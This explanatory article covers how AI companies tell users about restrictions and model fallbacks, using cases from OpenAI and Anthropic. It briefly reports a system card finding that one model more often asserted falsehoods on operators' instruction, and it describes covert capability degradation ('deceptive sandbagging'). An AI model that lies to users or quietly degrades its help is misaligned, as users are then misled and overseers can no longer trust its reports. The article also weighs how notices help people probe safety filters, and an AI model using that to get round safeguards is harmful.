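# How AI systems should tell users about restrictions and reduced autonomy, and whether explanation calibrates trust

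## What restriction, reduced autonomy and calibrated trust mean

AI systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and software agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) often work under limits that their users cannot see. The company that develops a model may block certain topics, a business that builds a product on the model may add limits of its own, and an employer's administrator may switch off some of the product's tools. A restriction is any limit that someone places on what a system may do or answer, regardless of what it is able to do. Reduced autonomy is a restriction on acting alone, which means the system must ask, wait or hand over when it could otherwise proceed. A notice is any message, label or signal from which a user learns that a restriction exists or has just taken effect. Designers have to decide what a notice should include and find out whether people who read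 it go on to rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Research on this kind of reliance began with autopilots and factory controllers, decades before chatbots.

Suppose a pharmacologist asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to suggest changes to a drug molecule. A classifier, an automated safety check that runs on every request, flags the question because drug design can serve medicine or weapons. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Claude then re-runs the request on Opus 5, a less capable model. This switch is called a fallback. The pharmacologist sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus 5 until they switch back by hand.

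The label shows the pharmacologist which model answered. It would help to know what to do next and what triggered the flag, since the classifiers also read files, web results and stored memory and may have reacted to text the pharmacologist never typed. But whether to believe the answer depends on how much worse Opus 5 is at this kind of question. That is hard to state in a notice, because the gap may be large for one molecule and nil for another. The model's name is little help unless the user already knows how the two models compare.

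### What changes for the user

Restrictions differ in what the user receives. A refusal usually gives the user no answer. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. The user loses time and help but receives no answer that could mislead them. The exception is a refusal that arrives partway through a reply, which leaves the user with a fragment. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, advises treating the fragment as incomplete and discarding it.

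A partial answer is usable but incomplete. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a developer who has told the assistant to use only metric units. A user then asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant admits it can't answer in miles and gives the distance as about 150 million kilometers. It disapproves of a reply that gives the same figure without the admission, because the omission misleads the user.

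With a fallback, the user gets a complete answer from a different and usually weaker model. A lost tool or data source can be just as hard to notice. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that makes it harder for attackers to extract private data by hiding instructions in web pages or files. The setting limits web browsing to cached pages, and OpenAI warns that search results may be "limited, unavailable, or stale". An answer about last week's prices may then be based on an old page but read just as fluently.

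A required approval affects what an AI system does more than the answers it gives. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's AI assistant has no authority to give refunds, which an in-store associate must approve. The customer needs to know who decides on the refund, even though nothing is wrong with the assistant's information.

Finally, a limit can cover a whole account. Lockdown Mode also fits here, since a user can turn it on for a personal account and a workspace administrator can impose it through a role. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company uses to refine its safeguards, and directs security researchers and life scientists to verification programs where they can apply for wider access. So two people may ask the same question and get different treatment, and rewording it may not help the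 person whose account has less access.

These kinds overlap, as Lockdown Mode shows, and sorting them is useful only because it separates limits that users notice by themselves from limits that they don't. Users will notice a refusal or a request for approval, but they can easily mistake a partial answer, a fallback or a stale search result for normal service. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls it "deceptively sandbagging" to give a worse response while implying that it is the best available.

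### May not, cannot, may be wrong

A restriction limits what an AI system is permitted to do. To users, incapacity and uncertainty look much like restriction. Incapacity means the system lacks the skill, data or tool for a task, and permission would not change that. Uncertainty means the system has answered, but the answer may be wrong.

Restriction, incapacity and uncertainty each call for a different response from the user. A user who meets a restriction should look for another route, such as a different provider, a verified account or a person with authority. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. If the system is incapable of the task, the user needs a different tool, and arguing or applying for access won't help. If the system is uncertain, the user has reason to check the answer. ChatGPT's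 standing disclaimer about checking important facts covers uncertainty but not restrictions.

In ordinary English, "can't" may mean that a system is unable to do something or that it isn't allowed to. OpenAI approves the reply "I can't answer in miles" for a model that could easily do the conversion. "I'm not authorized to provide refunds" is clearer because it can only mean a restriction.

Mistaking a restriction for an incapacity can also give a user the wrong picture of the system, since developers tend to restrict what their models do well. For example, biology questions to Opus 5 are not redirected to another model. Anthropic says this is because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, and dual-use biology requests to it are redirected to Opus 5. A user might conclude from the switch that Opus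 5.5 is bad at biology, when it is the more capable of the two models.

The pharmacologist's case involves all three. A restriction on Fable 5.2 meant that a less capable model answered, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. A notice that mentions only the switch of models leaves the user to work out why it happened and how it affects the answer's reliability.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

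The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Put simply, trust is a willingness to depend on the system. Reliance is the behavior of accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output.

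Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, and many things can intervene before anyone acts on it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. The pharmacologist may doubt the Opus answer and use it anyway because a report is due in an hour.

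Recent studies also find a gap between trust and reliance. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted human experts more than AI on matters of knowledge but relied on the AI more, because it did better on the social side of asking for help. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and noted one experiment in which people who saw the AI make errors lowered their trust ratings more than their reliance. The review is small, and most of its studies did not measure behavior after an error. Still, designers who ask users only how much they trust a system won't learn what users do with its output.

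Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how well the system performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution and specificity, which are especially important for restrictions. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or mode (functional specificity) or to a particular moment (temporal specificity). A fallback is a change of mode in the middle of a conversation. A user whose trust in "Claude" is about right on average, but low in specificity, will treat the Opus answer exactly like the Fable answers before it. The main purpose of a fallback notice is to make the user's trust more specific.

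Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding failures of behavior misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for about a day and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

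Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 99 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten notices go to people whose requests were harmless. These figures are invented, though Anthropic does call its Fable safeguards "intentionally broad". People who see many such notices may well stop reading them, or stop using the product for that kind of work.

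### Two rates, and why less trust is not better trust

Reliance becomes measurable once someone knows which outputs were right. Two rates do most of the work:

- overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Calibrated trust requires avoiding both overreliance and underreliance. Underreliance gets less attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm, and cites earlier work in which some users hesitated to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than people.

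The table uses invented counts to show how the rates change when the same user sees no warning, a general warning that AI makes mistakes, or a warning that appears only on topics where the system is weak. In each case, the user receives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Warning | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Answers handled correctly (of 100) |
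|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 10% | 90% | 74 |
| General | 60 | 15 | 25% | 75% | 65 |
| Weak topics only | 72 | 3 | 10% | 15% | 89 |

The general warning lowers trust and reduces overreliance, but it makes the user warier of right and wrong answers alike. The user now accepts 75% of each, rejecting 3 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones than before, and so handles fewer answers correctly. The warning is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for restaurant recommendations.

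*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), drawing on earlier work, defines appropriate reliance as the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and act on the difference. This is a better test than two common shortcuts. The first is counting how often users follow the AI. In the table, the general warning and the targeted one both lead to 75 acceptances, so the count does not distinguish them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used such counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, though the two are distinct concepts. The second shortcut is comparing overall acceptance with overall accuracy. By that standard the general warning looks like a success, because it lowers acceptance from 90% to 75% for a system that is right 80% of the time.

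The rates don't show how many wrong answers the user acts on, and that number can change when a system falls back to a weaker model. If the weaker model is right 60 times in 100 and the user, unaware of the switch, still accepts 90% of its answers, overreliance stays at 90%, but the number of wrong answers the user acts on doubles from 18 to 36. An evaluation of a fallback notice therefore has to report counts as well as rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can also be partly correct, so someone has to decide what counts as accepting it. Finer measures exist, but these two rates are enough to interpret most of the experiments.

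### Explaining an answer and giving a reason for a limit

In this field, "explanation" can mean either a reason for a restriction or an account of how or why a system reached a particular output. Anthropic's developer guide contains both. When a classifier declines a request, the response can include a field called "explanation", which gives a reason such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." According to the guide, developers can also still ask Claude to explain its answer, for example by giving the evidence behind a result.

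An explanation of an answer might help a user judge whether the answer is right, if it exposes a bad step or a missing fact. The reason for a restriction can't help with that judgment. Knowing that a classifier flagged a possible cyber risk helps a user decide whether the block was a mistake and where else to go, but it doesn't show whether the fallback model's code works. A system can disclose a restriction without giving the reason for it. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining where that seems prudent, but requires it to be open about the fact that it isn't helping.

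Most experiments concern explanations of answers. In a typical example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw evidence and explanations for an AI system's outputs, and the study measured how often they chose to use the system's predictions. The paper sorts remedies for overreliance into those that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Reasons for restrictions don't fit well into either group, and the participants were judging answers, not limits on what the system was allowed to do. Applying these experiments to a notice about why a model was switched is therefore a fairly large extrapolation.

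## Deciding whether the user should be told

Everyone who triggers a restriction sees the same notice, so information that helps a pharmacologist with a harmless question may also help someone testing which phrasings get past the filter. Companies have handled this differently, and twice in 2026 a major developer restricted a model before all the affected users could see that it had done so.

### Four policies

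A company can stay silent about a restriction or disclose it in one of three levels of detail. A bare notice tells the user that a limit applied but not why. A category notice names the kind of request involved, such as biology or cybersecurity. A full explanation gives the reason, including the rule the company applied and the part of the request that triggered it.

| Policy | What the user gets | What someone probing for the boundary gets |
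|---|---|---|
| Silence | An answer that looks normal, or a failure with no apparent cause | Only what they can infer from the quality of many answers |
| Bare notice | Knowledge that something is missing or different, and a reason to look elsewhere | A yes or no for every attempt |
| Category notice | Also a way to judge whether the flag was a mistake, and where to apply for access | Also the name of the filter that reacted |
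| Full reason | Also what to change or dispute | Also what to change to get past the filter |

Of the steps toward fuller disclosure, going from silence to a bare notice most helps someone probing for ways around a restriction. A notice lets the prober learn from one request whether a phrasing gets through, rather than having to judge by the quality of the answers, which varies anyway. Suppose a hidden limit lowers the success rate on some kind of programming task from 80% to 60%. To detect the drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), the prober needs about 80 tasks that the limit affects and 80 comparable tasks that it doesn't, and has to run another round of tests for each new phrasing.

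Someone trying to misuse the system learns much less from the category than from the notice itself, because a person who has just asked about a virus can guess that a biology filter reacted. An honest user gains more from the category, because the flag may have come from text they never typed and the way to get wider access can depend on the field. Anthropic, for example, runs separate verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So a company that already notifies users usually has little reason to withhold the category. One exception may be distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. A distillation filter could rely on patterns across many accounts, and naming the category would then show the people running those accounts that the company has found them.

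Giving users the full reason is harder to defend as a general policy, because a system that tells the pharmacologist which phrase to remove would also tell people trying to evade the restriction.

A company can also publish a general policy on restrictions without telling users when it restricts a particular answer. Readers of the policy then know that some answers are restricted but can't tell which ones. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5 in June 2026.

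### How three quiet limits came to light

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from a different model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then explained on X that the company was testing a router that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was responding if they asked.

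Apart from the concern about evaders, a decent argument for not telling users here is that a person in distress may take a safety banner as a rebuke when that could do harm. But telling users only when they ask helps only those who already suspect that the model was switched. A small label with the model's name under each reply would probably have informed everyone else without seeming like a rebuke.

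On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, along with its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI's guide for Codex users, *Cyber Safety*, explained that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. Rerouting was already in place, but only the latest alpha version of the command-line tool could show users a message about it. OpenAI expected to add the message to its other clients within days.

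Users who read the raw records could find out sooner, because the server's response named the model that had answered. In a Hacker News thread, *Ask HN*, a user of GPT-5.3-Codex posted a response from February 12 that named GPT-5.2. The user later reported that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. At the time, many of the safety checks applied to whole accounts, so a flag could presumably affect work unrelated to security.

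OpenAI described the rerouting in its guide and doesn't seem to have wanted to keep it secret, but it started rerouting before most of its products could display the notice. A company can avoid this by releasing the safeguard and the notice together, unless the danger is too urgent to wait a few days.

Four months later, Anthropic was deliberately silent about one restriction. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these filters passed a request to Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model. The post didn't mention a limit on help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic disclosed that limit only in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model.

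*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the card, which Anthropic has since changed. The company wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. They would instead alter the request or the model's workings so that Fable 5 gave less effective help. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It listed work such as building the infrastructure for training large models and designing chips for machine learning.

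Critics responded within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some critics rejected the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that it would increase the imbalance of power because Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research.

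Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and called the hidden limit the damaging part. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the limit legitimate but Anthropic's initial handling of it a serious mistake. The hidden limit caused the greater scandal even though the visible filters, which triggered in up to 5% of sessions, affected far more people.

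Anthropic changed its policy on June 10 after backlash. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API, the interface for other companies' software, would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

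The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners) lists the revision in an entry dated June 11. Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden safeguards with a description of the visible fallback, and removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models running the earlier safeguards. Readers who want the original announcement therefore need a copy such as Willison's.

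Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, still discusses the first version, which Anthropic describes there as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with signs of apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs. The prototypes' failures suggest that it is hard to weaken a model on one subject without affecting the rest. A user who encountered such a failure could not have distinguished it from an ordinary fault.

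### The case for silence

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the statement in which Anthropic abandoned its policy of not telling users and explained why it had adopted it. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release a model sooner with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because a narrow hidden filter affects fewer honest users than a broad visible one, and Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false positives.

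But the harm from false positives depends on how much each one affects the user, as well as on how many there are. If a user loses five minutes to a notice but an hour to debugging an unexplained bad answer, a visible filter can flag ten times as many harmless requests as a hidden one and still waste less time. Also, no one outside Anthropic could check that the hidden filter made few mistakes, because the people it wrongly affected had no reason to complain.

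The drawbacks of making the restriction visible may also have been modest. As of September 2026, Anthropic lists frontier model development among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates, although it gives no figures and compares them only with its other filters. Anthropic also makes probing more expensive without hiding anything, by charging for requests that the filters in these three categories block before any output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay, which is somewhat unfair.

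Hiding a limit can also delay a competitor or a hostile state. A rival that sees a notice can move its work to another model at once, while one that doesn't may spend weeks building on weakened answers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. That is a reason to have the limit, but the visible version covers the same kind of work. The only added benefit of hiding it is the delay, which depends on the rival not knowing about the limit.

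The secrecy would have worked best against the people Anthropic had least reason to stop. Anthropic had announced the limit in a public document, so any serious rival could know about it. A well-funded laboratory can also afford to run the 160 test tasks in the example above, many times if necessary. A graduate student whose training code is mysteriously slow probably can't, and will tend to blame the code.

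### The case for disclosure

The most direct argument for disclosure is that users who don't know quality has dropped will act on degraded work. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but expected the effect to be concentrated in a few organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). The share was probably lower because they were probably heavier users than average, but some teams could still have received degraded answers regularly.

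A defender of the policy could reply that Anthropic meant to slow these organizations. This defense holds for the organizations it identified correctly, but the original card did not distinguish them from organizations doing harmless work that resembled frontier development.

Hidden limits also corrupt research results. Anthropic's published scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming tasks, indicate the size of the problem. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety filter intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If those trials account for the whole gap, the interventions lowered the average score on them by about 18 percentage points.

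The company could see these fallbacks, so it could report how often they happened alongside the score. It also gave no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cyber filter blocks that kind of task. An outside evaluator who didn't know about the limit could not have done either, and would have attributed the whole loss in performance to the model.

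A score measured with the limits in place describes what customers get, which may be all that someone choosing a product needs. It is the wrong number for someone studying what the model is capable of, and it may change whenever the company adjusts a filter.

People also can't appeal a limit they don't know about. OpenAI asked Codex users to report rerouting they thought was wrong, and offered identity verification through a program called Trusted Access. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its filters. A company that hides a limit loses these reports, which are among the few ways it can find its own mistakes. Attackers can also appeal and lie about their work, so both companies' access programs involve verification. The Hacker News user's experience suggests that verification doesn't always settle the matter.

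Finally, doubt spreads to answers that nobody has touched. Suppose the model gives a bad answer 10% of the time normally and 40% of the time under a hidden limit. An engineer who builds training infrastructure, and whose requests the limit affects 30% of the time, gets a bad answer. The chance that the limit was responsible is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 63%.

If the limit affects only 0.03% of a user's requests, the same calculation gives about 0.12%, or one bad answer in 800. So the engineer's suspicion is reasonable, but nearly everyone else would have almost no basis for it. But users don't know which of these rates applies to them, and a bad answer looks the same in both cases.

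There are signs of this in the Codex case. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant linked the rerouting to suspected experiments with other models and complained that users did not really have a choice of model. By June, developers had also complained that year about quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Secrecy is not to blame for all such doubt, because models give bad answers for many reasons and some users will suspect the company whatever it does.

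Disclosure also helps users who never see a notice. If a company shows one every time a limit applies, a user who gets a bad answer without a notice can conclude that no limit caused it. Anthropic promised in June that users would see the fallback every time it happened, and a single hidden exception would undo much of this benefit. The benefit also depends on users believing the company, which is harder once they have caught it hiding something.

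Legal duties aside, a category notice is the best default for limits based on a request's topic. It tells honest users nearly everything they can act on, and tells someone probing the limits little more than a bare notice would. The company can usually keep the exact trigger private. Silence is easier to justify when the company has good evidence about a particular account, such as membership in a known distillation network, because few honest users are then at risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to a limit on a whole subject, which will affect students and researchers as well as rivals.

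### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules that seem to forbid hidden degradation. Like Claude's constitution, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets a model withhold its reasons for refusing but not hide the refusal itself. The assistant should either do its best or make clear where it has refused. Both documents require at least a bare notice and leave it to judgment whether to give the category or the full reason.

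Operators are businesses that build products on a model and give it instructions that users don't see. A shop might not want customers or competitors to read how it has configured its assistant. Claude's constitution lets an operator keep those instructions private. Claude may decline to reveal them, but its honesty rules don't allow it to claim that it has none. An operator can also give Claude a different name and personality and ask it not to say which model the product runs on. If a user asks, Claude can decline to answer but should not deny being Claude.

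By default, OpenAI lets the assistant reveal a developer's instructions to a user who asks, unless the developer objects or the context suggests that they would. When the assistant withholds them, it should be open about it. OpenAI is more permissive than Anthropic about personas and allows a developer to give the assistant one with another model's name. Anthropic is also firmer on refusals, since Claude must tell users what it can't help with even if an operator instructs it not to.

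However, these rules govern a model's own choices, and in all three cases the company's systems imposed the limit. ChatGPT's router selected the model that would receive a message before that model produced any text. With Fable 5, the company altered the request or the model, so the user received what the constitution calls deceptive sandbagging even if the model was performing as well as it could. To benefit users, a rule about openness has to cover the whole service. Asking the model is also a poor substitute for a notice, because the model may have no information about a filter that acted on it.

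Even where the rules apply, models follow them imperfectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed operators' instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A model may well consider a false explanation of why a product can't help harmless. An operator that wants users to know about a restriction should put the notice in the interface, where it doesn't depend on the model's judgment in each conversation.

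### Whether the policies still hold

Anthropic has kept the visible fallback for frontier model development. It now covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (released in November 2026), and sends these requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The category is still narrow and includes distributed training infrastructure, the design of machine-learning chips, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic also applies fallbacks or blocks to a narrow set of requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the question of whether to tell users also arises for its less powerful models.

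How much Anthropic discloses depends on how people reach the model. Its June revision of the system card described an app notice that names the model that took over, and an API response that gives a reason with a structured category. By that description, developers were told the category, while ordinary users were guaranteed only a notice without one. Developers then decide how much of the category to pass on.

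OpenAI has moved toward saying less in its products. According to OpenAI, some models and app versions still use older notices that refer to multiple flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk, while the newer wording is "This content can't be shown". The older notices could read as accusations, and OpenAI stresses that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. The new wording is gentler, but it gives a wrongly flagged biologist less information. OpenAI still names the category in its API. If its systems detect enough suspicious traffic, it may temporarily revoke access to certain models, and requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy".

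## Writing the notice: what is limited, why, and what the user can do

The category is only one part of a category notice. The user may also need to know what changed, which requests the limit covers, how it affects the current answer, how long it lasts, what to do next and how to contest it.

The table gives a weak and a strong wording for each part of the notice, using the example of the pharmacologist whose drug-design question went from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5. The wordings are illustrations, but the strong ones match what Anthropic has published about its models.

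| Part | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "We've adjusted your experience." | "Opus 5 wrote this answer, not Fable 5.2." |
| Requests covered | "Some topics are limited." | "This happens with many questions about drug design, toxicology and virology." |
| Reason | "This may violate our policies." | "An automated check flagged this as biology that someone could misuse. Harmless research can set it off too." |
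| Effect on this answer | "Opus 5 is a highly capable model." | "Opus 5 is weaker at long research problems, so check any molecule it suggests." |
| Duration | "This is temporary." | "This chat will stay on Opus 5 until you change the model." |
| Next step | "Please try again." | "Edit the flagged message before you switch back, or the check may flag it again." |
| Contesting it | "Contact support." | "Report a mistake with Send feedback. Research organizations can apply for wider access." |

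Most of the weak wordings are true, but they wouldn't change what the pharmacologist does next. "Please try again" is bad advice here because the flagged message is still in the conversation and may trigger the check again. "This may violate our policies" is an accusation, which is unfair if most people who read it asked something harmless.

The strong wordings come to about 90 words, which is too long to put above every answer. If there is room for only two sentences, they should cover what changed and how it affects the answer, because the user may act on the answer right away and can look up the rest later. If the system refuses, there is no answer to misjudge, so the two sentences should cover the reason and the next step instead.

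### Anthropic's fallback notice, part by part

When a Fable model falls back, the label on the answer shows what changed, and Anthropic leaves the details to a help article, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An earlier version of the article called the fallback Anthropic's "next-most-capable model" and added that for most legitimate requests Opus "should give you a helpful answer". The current version calls it "a less capable model" and drops the reassurance. The franker wording is an improvement because an answer can be helpful and still be worse than the one the user would otherwise have received.

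The label helps only where a product displays it. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the code editor Cursor suspected that some requests were going to Opus 4.8. A reply confirmed that Cursor had no separate indicator for fallbacks and still showed those requests as Fable 5.

Developers who do add a label can get it wrong in two ways, judging by Anthropic's June 2026 guide. First, if a classifier stops a reply mid-stream, the fallback model can continue from the text already shown, and a single label then misattributes part of the answer. Second, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies carry no fallback marker because no model declined anything, so a product that shows its notice only when the marker is present will leave them unlabelled. Developers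 should therefore check which model served every response.

The help article names three categories of covered requests (offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology and frontier model development) and gives examples of each. It also contains the most useful advice for the pharmacologist, that Anthropic doesn't currently recommend Fable models for professional work in biology or drug development. Anyone who reads that before starting can pick another model and avoid the fallback.

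The matching article for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is better on this part because Anthropic also lists what users can still do. They can ask Opus 5.5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and can use either model to scan source code for vulnerabilities. Without such a list, a user may think a restriction on virology applies to all medical questions.

The reason is harder to get right, because the classifiers read files, search results and stored memory as well as the message. Anthropic's advice to edit the message won't help if the message was harmless and an attached file triggered the check. A notice could identify the source without revealing the phrase, as in "The check reacted to an attached file, not to your message." This gives little away, because an attacker could learn the same thing by resending the message without the file. Identifying the source may be technically difficult,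 though, because a classifier that scores a whole conversation at once may not show which part raised the score. The company would then have to rerun it on separate parts. Until it can do that, the notice should at least list the possible sources.

Developers receive the reason for a refusal in two fields, a category and a short explanation. Both are empty when the refusal fits no named category, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. A product that fills in a template therefore needs a sentence for that case, such as "The check gave no category", or it may print a blank or a guess. Anthropic's category definitions are also worth copying because they include a point missing from the guide's sample explanation, that benign work can trigger each topic filter.

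The article is clear about duration and next steps. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. Users can also turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit it or send it to a weaker model by hand. Pausing suits the pharmacologist, for whom a weaker answer about a molecule may be worse than none, but it suits an overnight coding task badly because the work stops until someone comes back. A hurried user might also think that turning off the setting turns off the safety check. Adding the sentence "Fable won't answer flagged requests either way" would prevent this.

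The weakest part is the explanation of how to contest a decision. Anthropic provides a feedback button for reporting mistakes but doesn't promise to reconsider anyone's request. Verification is a more promising route, but the article about Fable models covers it incompletely. For security work, the article points to the Cyber Verification Program, which applies to Opus, and for biology it says only that the company plans to consider ways of widening access. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organizations access to Claude's most capable models for internal research, appears in the article about Opus 5, so a pharmacologist using Fable 5.2 would have to read about a different model to find it.

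### The effect depends on the task

Telling users that the fallback model is "less capable" is probably accurate but barely helps them, because the gap between two models varies so much from task to task. In June 2026, when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic published scores for both. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials falling back, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself. The gap was much wider on FrontierCode, where a model has to solve real issues from open-source projects. Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the main set of tasks and Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%. On a harder subset called Diamond, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%.

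A user doing ordinary command-line work could reasonably ignore a switch between these models, but one with a problem like those in Diamond should expect the weaker model to do less than half as well. The 1.6-point gap on Terminal-Bench understates how much performance drops in a fallback, because Opus 4.8 did part of the work in a fifth of Fable 5's trials. Judging by Mythos 5's score of 88.0%, the underlying models are 5.3 points apart on that benchmark.

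Even 5.3 points may be too low for the tasks that fall back. If each of those trials had lost only the average gap, Fable 5 would have scored

88.0 − (0.209 × 5.3) ≈ 86.9%.

Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. Some of that may be chance. Otherwise, either the stronger model had an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or changing models halfway itself lowered the score. A company that states the effect of a fallback should therefore measure it on the requests that fall back, because an average over all requests can be misleading.

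Refusals vary even more by task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers and 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A notice that gave biologists the overall figure would badly mislead them, even though the figure is accurate.

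A good effect statement names the kind of task. For the hardest coding problems, Anthropic could have written in June, "In our tests, Opus 4.8 solved about half as many problems like this one as Fable 5 did." The pass rates on Diamond were 14.5% for Opus 4.8 and 30.2% for Fable 5. For command-line work, Anthropic could have written that the two models did about equally well.

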